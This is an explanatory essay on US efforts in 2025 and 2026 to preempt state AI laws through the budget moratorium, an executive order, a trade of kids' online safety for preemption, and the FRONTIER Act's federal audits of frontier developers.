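States had been passing AI laws while Congress passed very few. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed many of them in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Colorado's law required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. California's required developers to publish information about their training data, and Utah's required some businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 gave people rights over imitations of their voices, which mattered a great deal in Nashville. None of these laws dealt with catastrophic risks from frontier models, but legislators in California and New York were working on laws that did, and a ten-year halt would have covered those too.

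On 13 May 2025 a House committee added the halt, usually called the moratorium, to the Republican budget bill, which carried President Trump's tax and spending cuts. It would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Before the full House voted, the drafters limited the ban to systems in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May. A few days later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for it, wrote that she hadn't known about the AI provision and would otherwise have voted no, according to Fox News. If she had, the bill would have failed 214 to 215.

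The Senate could not take up the House text as it stood because it was part of a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation is a fast track for bills that change taxes and spending. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators, but debate on a reconciliation bill has a time limit, so a simple majority can pass it. Republicans held 53 seats. The lower threshold also makes these bills useful for passing unrelated provisions, and in 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 of them in one bill. The Senate adopted the Byrd rule to keep such provisions out.

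*The Senate's Byrd Rule* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that any senator may object to a provision as "extraneous". The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official. If the objection succeeds, the provision comes out of the bill and the rest survives. Overturning the ruling takes 60 votes. Two of the rule's six tests threatened the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it does not change federal spending, revenue, or the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money. It is also extraneous if its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its other effects.

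The House version would almost certainly have failed the first test, because a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Even Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who favoured one federal rule, told Fortune (2025) he wasn't sure the ban could get through Senate procedure. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote it. His text of 5 June added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that pays for high-speed internet connections. A state that wanted some of the new money would have to pause its AI rules for ten years, which made the ban a condition of federal spending. The text also set aside $25 million for contracts on AI infrastructure, and people close to the talks told Axios (2025) that this had helped it through the parliamentarian's review.

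The Byrd Rule therefore changed the terms of the deal as well as the drafting. The House would have taken a power away from the states and given them nothing in return, but the Senate had to offer them money. The $500 million it offered averages $10 million a state.

### How much money was at stake

Cruz said the condition covered only the new $500 million, while Cantwell said it covered all $42.45 billion. The dispute arose because the Commerce Department had already committed the $42.45 billion in BEAD money to the states, but the states had not yet passed any of it on to the companies that would build the networks.

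One clause in Cruz's text supported him by applying the condition to money committed after the bill became law. But another let the department take back "grant funds" from any state that broke the pause, without specifying which funds. Bullock and Arnold (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that a state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the pause, even unintentionally, could lose its whole BEAD grant. Cantwell went further in a memo, *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*. She argued that every state would be committing its old money to builders after the bill became law, and so would have to certify that it had paused its AI laws even if it wanted no new money. She gave the example of Utah, with its $317 million.

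By the end of June the two sides were closer than the headline figures suggested. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025), Cruz's office accepted that a state taking the extra money might have its BEAD funding rescinded. The office insisted that taking the money was voluntary, but the two sides still disagreed about whether a state could safely refuse it.

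That mattered because most states that valued their AI laws would have been sensible to refuse the money. If the government had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old, Utah would have received about $3.7 million and put $317 million at risk by accepting it. So if Cruz was right, the moratorium would have bound only the states that didn't much mind giving up their AI laws. If Cantwell was right, it would have bound nearly all of them, but only by threatening internet projects in the states that Republican senators represented. Neither reading would have helped a senator round up votes.

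The parliamentarian cleared the text over the weekend of 21 June and reopened her review a few days later. On 27 June she decided the provision could stay if its terms applied only to the new $500 million, according to a statement by Senate Democrats in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), Arnold and Bullock wrote that the wording still had two defects. They repeated that it reached all the BEAD money, and added that it seemed to let private parties enforce the ban. An AI company sued by a state could ask a federal judge to throw the case out. They argued that a grant's terms can include a state's promise not to enforce its laws, but not a right for companies that are not party to the grant. The Senate never had to settle either point.

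### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Among Republicans, Cruz most needed to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. She wanted to protect the ELVIS Act and had spent years trying to pass a federal law on children's safety online. Axios reported that in the last week of June she privately offered Cruz a two-year pause that would exempt existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits and rules on children's safety. This would have changed little for the states apart from a short freeze on new laws. The talks failed, and on 27 June her office announced that she would move to strike the provision, but she and Cruz reached a deal two days later.

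The new version cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and a person's rights in their name, likeness and voice. But the exemption applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Arnold and Bullock (2025), in a second commentary titled *The AI Moratorium*, explained within hours why this qualification probably defeated the purpose. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, because AI is used to imitate singers' voices, so its burden on AI is disproportionate by design. They thought the qualification more likely applied to the whole list than only to its last item, the common law made by judges, because a comma came before the qualifying words and because general common law is the item least likely to single out AI. A coalition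 of more than 130 organisations made the same objection about children's safety laws, many of which legislators had written specifically for algorithms.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the compromise in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It noted that earlier drafts already exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those not aimed at AI in particular, and argued that the new text only gave examples. It expected the abuse to come instead from states presenting AI rules as general ones.

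If R Street was right, Blackburn's named exemptions gave her nothing that the earlier text had not, and her only gain was the cut in the ban's length to five years. Critics thought she had done worse than that, because the new text added a burden test to the earlier exemption for general laws. Arnold and Bullock thought that laws on data protection and facial recognition, previously safe, might now fall under the ban. If companies could sue, they could tie up even a valid law in court for much of the five years.

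Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June, less than a day after striking it. She said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July, during a 27-hour session of amendment votes. Cruz himself voted for it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only vote against. Later that day the Senate passed the bill, with Vice President Vance breaking a tie, and Trump signed it on 4 July without the moratorium.

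### Why the deal collapsed

| Party | Asked to give up | Offered in return |
|---|---|---|
| States | Enforcement of most AI laws for ten years, then five | A share of $500 million |
| Republican senators | Their own states' AI laws | Nothing beyond a tax bill they already supported |
| Blackburn | Her amendment to strike the provision | A shorter pause and uncertain exemptions |
| AI companies | Nothing | Relief from state laws |
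| People whom the state laws protected | That protection | No federal rule in its place |

In the invented example that opened the first section, senators traded state laws for federal audits. The text of the broadband deal included no federal safeguard in return for halting state laws. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, complained that it offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

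One explanation of the collapse is that the people who stood to lose were unusually well placed to object. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the provision. The governors' letter was probably the most awkward for Republicans, because it praised the budget bill but asked Congress to remove this one "small portion" (Republican governors, 2025). All of their states except Georgia had two Republican senators. The farmers' neighbours in Buchanan and Tullock's township had no such advocates. But the governors wrote on 27 June, and Blackburn still made her deal with Cruz two days later, so their opposition wasn't enough by itself.

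Distrust of the wording better explains the timing. Blackburn accepted the deal on Sunday, critics criticized the text in detail overnight, and by Monday evening she had withdrawn. She blamed the language in her statement, but she also said that Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's safety and online privacy. No redrafting of an exemption could have met that demand. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed.

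He may have been right, and that points to a third factor, which was how easily senators could reject the moratorium without rejecting the rest of the bill. Any senator could propose striking the provision, and a simple majority could remove it without affecting the tax cuts. If all 47 Democrats voted to strike, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn could defend Tennessee's laws and still vote for the president's bill the same day. House members had a single vote on the whole bill, which protected the moratorium, and it passed there in a harsher form, without an exemption for children's safety.

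The comparison is imperfect because opposition was much better organised by late June than it had been in May. Still, it probably mattered most that senators could drop the provision without defeating the tax bill. The states' objections made some Republicans want to drop it, and the wording gave Blackburn her reason, but it is hard to believe she would have brought down the whole bill to do so. The size of the vote is weaker evidence, because once the provision was certain to lose, there was no point in going on record for it. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, warned fellow opponents that not all 99 senators who voted to remove the provision opposed preemption. Alvarez attributed the defeat to how Cruz had bent the proposal to fit the reconciliation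 rules.

Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that Blackburn's reversal on the deal had damaged trust in both the Senate and the House and stalled the children's safety bill she cared about most. The following year she proposed her own package, which combined limits on state AI laws with the federal protections she had said should come first.

### The case for one national rule

The moratorium's failure did not resolve its supporters' complaint about differing state rules. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, telling Cruz that it was very hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". R Street pointed to more than 1,000 AI-related measures in the states. Many of these concern study committees and school guidelines, but a small company can't know which measures matter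 without paying somebody to read them. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, conceded that small firms' worries about these costs "may not be baseless".

Another argument for halting state laws is democratic, and it is strongest for frontier models. A developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California requires a change in how developers train it, people in Ohio get the changed model too, though they cannot vote in California. Moreno's version was that AI "doesn't understand state borders". Supporters also argued that the delay and expense of dealing with 50 legislatures would help China.

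These are good reasons for Congress to write a national rule, but much weaker reasons to suspend state rules without one, as the moratorium would have done. Companies freed from state laws for five or ten years would have had little reason to want a federal law, and the states would have had nothing left to trade for one, though Cruz's allies could answer that suspending state laws first would let Congress legislate in peace. Alvarez also noted that the industry had opposed federal privacy bills that would have given it the uniform standard it asked for.

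### The executive order of December 2025

In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to put a similar provision in the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which again tied broadband money to state AI laws, this time without Congress.

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose their remaining "non-deployment" funds under BEAD, the money left over once a state has paid for its network connections. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their own discretionary grants, and the Justice Department was to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Telecompetitor's *Trump administration to states* quotes the order's description of its main targets, which were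 laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel developers to disclose or report information in ways that violate the Constitution. The second group matters most for AI safety because published safety plans and incident reports are compelled disclosures.

The order told White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws but exempt state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions applied only to the proposed law, not to the lawsuits or the broadband money. State legislators have nonetheless treated child safety as a safe subject for legislation.

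The order was a stronger bargaining tool than Cruz's provision. In Missouri, opponents of a bill on liability for AI warned that it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funding, nearly twice what Cruz had offered all the states combined. The order wasn't subject to the Byrd Rule, and a state's senators couldn't strike it by amendment. But its legal basis was weaker. Congress had created the broadband programme without this condition, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a similar one, so a state could reasonably argue in court that the president was adding terms to money Congress had already granted.

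The threat worked before anyone had tested that argument. The Commerce Department missed its March 2026 deadline and published no list. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Virginia's legislators still held back on AI bills that session because of the broadband money. MultiState tracks state legislation for business clients, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the threat from that of ordinary industry lobbying. The missing list may well have helped the administration, because legislators who don't know which laws will cost their state the money have reason to avoid any that might.

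The number of state AI bills kept rising in 2026, with sponsors from both parties, but their subject changed. By April, bills on frontier models in Nebraska, Florida and Utah had stalled or lost provisions under federal pressure, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

Tennessee state senator Ken Yager, a Republican, had a bill to regulate both large frontier models and companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends. On 24 March he told a committee that the bill was dear to his heart because it protected children. Two weeks later, after the White House intervened, he backed an amendment that removed the frontier model rules. Legislators in other states also turned increasingly to companion chatbots, since the administration had shown it would let those bills pass.

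## Children's online safety in exchange for limits on state AI laws

Unlike the 2025 budget bill, an ordinary bill could displace state AI laws directly, but it would need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, so they needed votes from at least seven Democrats.

In 2026 the White House tried to win those votes by offering children's safety legislation. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would make social media companies responsible for preventing certain harms to young users. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger package, which then died in the House. Blackburn sponsored a new version, which had 76 co-sponsors by June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Even if every other Republican senator had signed, at least 24 of the co-sponsors came from the Democratic side. Few of those 24 would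 have voted for limits on state AI laws alone, but a vote against protecting children is hard to explain to voters.

### What the White House offered to support

In June, Axios reported that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn over federal preemption of some state AI laws. In return, the White House would support the Senate's version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements.

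The central provision of the Senate's KOSA is a "duty of care", which would legally require platforms to take reasonable steps to avoid harms to minors such as eating disorders, compulsive use, depression and anxiety. The duty would cover features such as endless scrolling and the algorithms that choose what a user sees next. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, would enforce it.

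The NO FAKES Act would give people nationwide a property right in their own voice and likeness, which they could use against deepfakes, or AI-made imitations. Tennessee's ELVIS Act already gives that state's residents a similar right. Age verification would require online services to check users' ages, which in practice means checking adults too.

Free-speech groups objected to the whole combination. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* quotes the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, which argued that KOSA would let the FTC punish platforms for lawful speech and that age checks would effectively end anonymous use of the internet. A company can't know which post will make a teenager depressed, so the safest choice for it is to remove any post that might, including posts by people seeking help.

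Supporters say the duty concerns product design. This argument is strong for endless scrolling, which works the same way whatever the posts contain. It is weaker for recommendation algorithms, because choosing which posts to show is hard to separate from judging their content.

### Which state laws would have given way

Reports conflict on how far the package would limit state AI laws. Blackburn's office told Axios that it was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", and Roll Call described the pre-emption as covering state AI laws in some subject areas. The Next Web reported that the package would block state AI regulation for three years.

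The three-year figure almost certainly belongs to a different bill. The Next Web cites Axios as its source, but Axios attached the three-year block to a House proposal by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also describes that House draft. The Next Web credits Blackburn's package with two more of the House bill's features, a formally established federal centre for AI standards and a duty on some developers to address risks before releasing a model. It also reports that the preemption would work by subject, which is hard to reconcile with a general freeze.

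Blackburn was offering to displace state law only on the subjects her package covered, with no reported time limit. If the package covered imitations of a person's voice, for example, the federal rule would replace at least some state rules on imitation, but a state law on audits of frontier models would stay in force unless the package also dealt with audits. The number of subjects was still in dispute, and Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reported that factions within the White House disagreed about how far preemption should go.

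The disagreement was serious because the narrow version did little to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, which was what the White House wanted. A package limited to social media, deepfakes and age checks would mostly have displaced other kinds of law, including laws on children's safety, which Trump's executive order had proposed to leave alone. A broad version would have met the administration's aims, but Blackburn would then have been asking senators to give up state laws on subjects for which her package offered no federal rule, as in the 2025 bargain, though this time with popular bills attached.

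### From Blackburn's draft to the Oval Office

Blackburn was an unlikely but useful partner because she had helped to defeat the moratorium a year earlier. A package that paired preemption with federal protections would meet part of her objection to the moratorium. In March 2026 she published a long draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, built around protections for children, creators, communities and conservatives. She included conservatives because, she said, AI models censor their opinions.

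She was also running for governor of Tennessee, a state whose AI laws the deal would limit. Zweifel-Keegan thought in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that a legislative victory would help her campaign, as would an endorsement from Trump, who had declined to choose between her and another member of Congress in the race.

The White House met with conservative family groups and a network that supports survivors of sexual violence, and separately with companies that reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. People at the meetings said the administration wanted a package that could pass both chambers. It would not say which bills it supported, which made it hard to judge what it was offering.

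On 20 July Trump received Blackburn and Cruz in the Oval Office. Duball (2026) described the meeting in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, relying on press accounts. Trump gave no final endorsement. Cruz reportedly doubted that the package could pass the Senate, though according to a later report he backed it. The House and Senate had 33 shared working days left that year.

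Cruz had considered holding a committee session on AI bills in late July, but he cancelled plans for one before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on children's safety. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported that his committee approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August. The committee advanced four bills on children's online safety that day, including KOSA, and some of them were aimed at AI chatbots. The popular children's safety measures were now moving without the limits on state AI laws that the White House wanted in return.

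### Why the trade attracted so few buyers

The plan depended on Democrats wanting KOSA enough to give up state AI laws for it. Suppose a Democratic senator values KOSA at +5 and the loss of state AI laws at −4. The package is worth +1 to her, so she should vote for it if the alternative is nothing. But if KOSA might pass alone, she does better to refuse once she puts the chance above one in five, since a one-in-five chance of +5 is also worth +1. The Senate had passed KOSA 91 to 3, so refusing seemed reasonable.

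The White House could reply that KOSA's obstacle had always been the House, not the Senate. House Republican leaders had let the bill die in 2024, and a president of their own party might have changed their minds. That influence was probably the most valuable thing he had to offer. Blackburn said publicly that the White House had signalled its support for the duty of care.

The House then overwhelmingly passed a different bill on 29 June, a children's package called the KIDS Act. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, had agreed on the package. Its version of KOSA has no duty of care. Platforms would have to maintain "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: violent threats, sexual exploitation and abuse, drugs, gambling and deceptive financial practices. The list omits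 eating disorders, depression and compulsive use. The House version dilutes KOSA by covering fewer harms and by replacing a duty to prevent harm with a duty to have procedures.

But the House bill also sets only minimum standards, so states could pass stricter rules on the same subjects. Children's advocates could therefore choose between a weak federal rule that left state laws in place and a strong one that came with limits on state AI laws. Fifteen children's and medical groups endorsed the House bill. Blackburn refused to give up the duty of care, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat and KOSA's other leading supporter, called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

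Free-speech critics also disliked the House bill. Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt that although its KOSA section disclaims any age verification requirement, the rest of the bill sets so many different rules for minors that companies would find it safest to check everyone's age. Blackburn's package would have explicitly required age verification.

The advocates' alternative to a federal deal was also improving. Social media companies had already lost cases in New Mexico and California, and Cantwell claimed that the House bill would let them get such cases thrown out. On 26 August, 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia announced a settlement worth up to $17.1 billion with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Its terms include limits on teenagers' daily and nighttime use, more parental controls, age verification and an independent auditor (Lau, Frame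 and colleagues, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. In September California enacted 13 more children's online safety laws. State officials were winning much of what KOSA promised, at least from one company and in one large state, without giving up anything. Even before the settlement, Axios had found children's safety groups uncomfortable with preemption.

The negotiators also did not bring in Democrats, though no version could pass the Senate without at least seven of their votes. Duball described the party as mostly blocked out of digital policy. While Blackburn and the White House worked on their package, House Republicans pursued two others, the KIDS Act and the Obernolte–Trahan bill. Duball thought these competing efforts were partly why Trump and Cruz hesitated. Schumer, the Democratic leader, told Politico that he saw little room in the calendar.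 Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Schumer preferred to wait until after the election, when his party expected to have more bargaining power.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that from January the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44.

By early December Congress had enacted neither the package nor KOSA, and bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress convenes on 3 January. An amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill included a separate measure on lawsuits by victims of online sexual exploitation. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, concluded that the election had closed the Republicans' path to preemption for at least two years. That seems right for a package that Republicans write alone. But Trump keeps his veto, so he can still ask for limits on state AI laws in return for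 signing a children's safety bill, and Democrats will still need the votes of four Republican senators to end debate on one.

The linkage was not to blame for KOSA's failure. The House had refused the Senate's bill in 2024, before anyone tied it to state AI laws, and the dispute over the duty of care would have existed anyway. The linkage may have caused delay and made some advocates wary. It didn't produce what its supporters wanted, because the House showed in June that a children's safety bill could win a very large majority without AI preemption.

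### Whose safety

When Blackburn left the Oval Office, she said that Trump understood the need for federal standards to establish "AI guardrails" and protect children online. But the package, as Axios, Roll Call and Duball described it, did not require testing, audits or incident reporting for frontier models. Blackburn's broader March draft had required frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks. The list her office gave Axios in June did not mention that requirement.

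| Part of the package | Who would gain | Who would pay | Duties on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOSA | Children on social media and their parents | Social media platforms, and perhaps users whose posts they remove | None |
| NO FAKES Act | Performers and others whom AI can imitate | People and companies that make or spread imitations | None |
| Age verification | Children | Online services, and adults who must prove their age | None |
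| Preemption | AI companies | States, and people their laws protect | Could remove state duties, depending on scope |

The people listed in the first three rows would be no safer from a model that helped someone build a biological weapon, and KOSA's duty applies to social networks whether or not they use advanced AI. A senator could have voted for the whole package, truthfully told constituents that it protected children from technology companies, and left frontier models less regulated than before.

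The industry's interests were also divided. KOSA would have burdened Meta and Google through Instagram and YouTube, but preemption would have benefited them as AI developers, so they had reason to bargain over both. Anthropic, which runs no social network, would have gained any relief from state law while giving up almost nothing. The companies that gained most from the trade were not necessarily those KOSA burdened, and people who might have lost protection against accidents with powerful models had no particular reason to see KOSA as compensation.

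There is a reasonable case for putting children first. The harms are happening now and families can describe them, whereas legislators have to accept many claims about catastrophic risk on trust. Child safety laws can also produce real safeguards for AI products. Adam's Law, one of California's September laws, requires companies that run companion chatbots to keep protocols for users in crisis and to undergo outside child safety audits, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That gives lawmakers a working example of a mandatory AI audit, but an auditor who checks parental controls and crisis messages learns little about whether a model can break into a computer network.

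Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had introduced a Senate bill to require tests of frontier models before release and set up voluntary reporting of safety incidents. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The same month, according to Reuters reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Cruz was working with Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, but in return it would have let the federal government stop the release of a dangerous model.

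## Federal audits of frontier AI in exchange for limits on state AI laws

In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had already tried a trade like the one in the Senate draft, offering federal audits of frontier developers in return for a pause in state laws on how companies build AI. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on another preemption bill. Trahan was motivated by Mythos, a model with far stronger hacking abilities than earlier ones, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

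### The draft of June 2026

On 4 June they published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. The draft was 269 pages long, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and many of its 45 sections covered subjects such as AI lessons in schools and labour statistics.

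The safety sections reportedly covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also describes a revenue test of $500 million. Large developers would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and undergo an audit twice a year. Companies that broke these rules would have faced fines and court orders. The government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have licensed private firms, called independent verification organisations, to do the audits. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it write binding rules.

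In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It exempted general laws and some rules on what happens after a company releases a model.

GovTech reported that the draft also extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal 2035. That law, which was about to expire, protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats. Including an extension in a bill gives the expiring law's supporters a reason to vote for the rest. But the sponsors left the extension out of their next version, so it probably wasn't essential to the bargain.

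### Bullock's case for and against the draft

Charlie Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet introduced, but concluded that passing it as written would do more harm than good. Bullock was one of the two lawyers who had criticised the wording of the 2025 moratorium.

Bullock valued the federal half of the deal mainly because it let an agency write detailed rules. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, but it gives no agency explicit power to set standards for them, and the AI company pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors in that position to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. CAISI could have set minimum standards for audits, policed conflicts of interest and revoked licences. He also argues that AI might raise extremely serious national security problems within ten years. In his view, the federal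 government may then have to regulate AI much more heavily, and it can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months.

The system would have depended on the Commerce Department to run it. Bullock conceded that the department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns, but thought the law might still be worth having because a more willing government could use it later.

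Bullock objected most to the preemption. No earlier federal law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", and he expected courts to look at what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which states could not regulate. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be struck down if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft would therefore have removed popular protections for children without giving them anything in return. Blackburn's package had offered children a great deal but did not address frontier models.

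Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. He expected them to pass much stronger ones between 2027 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny, and feared that the draft would lock in the rules of 2026 indefinitely. In fact, the preemption would have expired after three years, but Congress could have extended it, and the companies would have had a strong reason to ask it to.

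He said he could accept a trade in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting would displace only state rules on those subjects. He thought most of the AI safety community would support it or at least stop opposing the bill.

Trahan's office argued in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would turn the leading state rules into national standards. That was a good argument for people in the 47 states without a frontier law that summer, but it didn't address what the other three might do next. The sponsors also argued, in an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it.

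Neither party's leaders backed the bill. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and their AI commission said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock asked which bill did. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the loss of state laws, and one safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), industry groups also objected, and Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, used the word "non-starter". The sponsors would have lost industry support if they had strengthened the audits, while narrowing preemption would have made the bill less useful to people who wanted one national rule.

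### The FRONTIER Act of July

On 23 July the same six members introduced a much shorter bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It kept the frontier rules and dropped the parts on schools, labour statistics and the cybersecurity law. It narrowed the preemption to disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, and it expressly protected state laws on harms to children. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the bill would preempt. The bill was close to the exchange Bullock had asked for, and he called it by far the best AI safety bill in a statement published by Trahan's office.

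The bill sets three tiers of duties, and each tier adds to the one before. The money tests cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outsider each year to check that it did; report regularly on risks from models used in-house |
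| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed auditor to judge, at least every six months, whether its safeguards are good enough |

Large developers could pass the yearly check by making modest commitments and keeping them. The licensed auditor applies a harder test, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but a company that expects enormous benefits could pass it while taking enormous risks. A company that spent $5 billion on training and sold nothing would need neither audit.

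Some rules became stricter between the June and July versions of the bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the June version gave developers 15 days to report an incident. The July bill also lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and is renewable. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $10 million a day.

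The emergency powers also came with protections for companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Under the bill, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through the emergency powers. The developer would get a hearing and could challenge a final order in court.

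The sponsors left several weaknesses in the bill's safeguards. A company that refuses to hire an auditor, or withholds records from one, can be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill sets no fine for failing to carry out the auditor's recommendations, unless the danger is serious enough for an emergency order. Bullock had found a similar gap in June. A regulation might close it, but he doubted that courts would accept such a broad reading of an agency's powers.

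The bill also makes auditors immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so their main reason to be strict would be the threat of losing their licence. The government could raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them, so it could not extend the law to equally dangerous models that developers learn to build with less computation.

The two sides of the bargain would also have taken effect at different times. The preemption section has no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, and unlike the June version it has no end date. Bullock's concern about locking in early rules therefore applies more to the July bill than to the draft he was criticising, though the July bill would preempt state law on far fewer subjects. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules for licensing auditors.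 The largest developers would then have up to a year after the first suitable auditor was licensed to hire one. The first report could come six months later, or about two years after enactment if officials acted promptly. The audit requirement would not take effect at all if no suitable auditor were licensed.

The implementing office is another weak point. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a second LessWrong post, points out that a single line in the definitions establishes it. The bill drops the $100 million a year that the June draft authorised for CAISI, and the only money it provides is a fee to cover the cost of registering developers.

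The sponsors also dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections. Bullock had thought them inadequate because they covered only employees who reported a breach of federal law, while *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* described them as the draft's best-designed part. The July bill would let employees report incidents confidentially but would give them no new protection against being fired for doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to this lack of protection and to the preemption.

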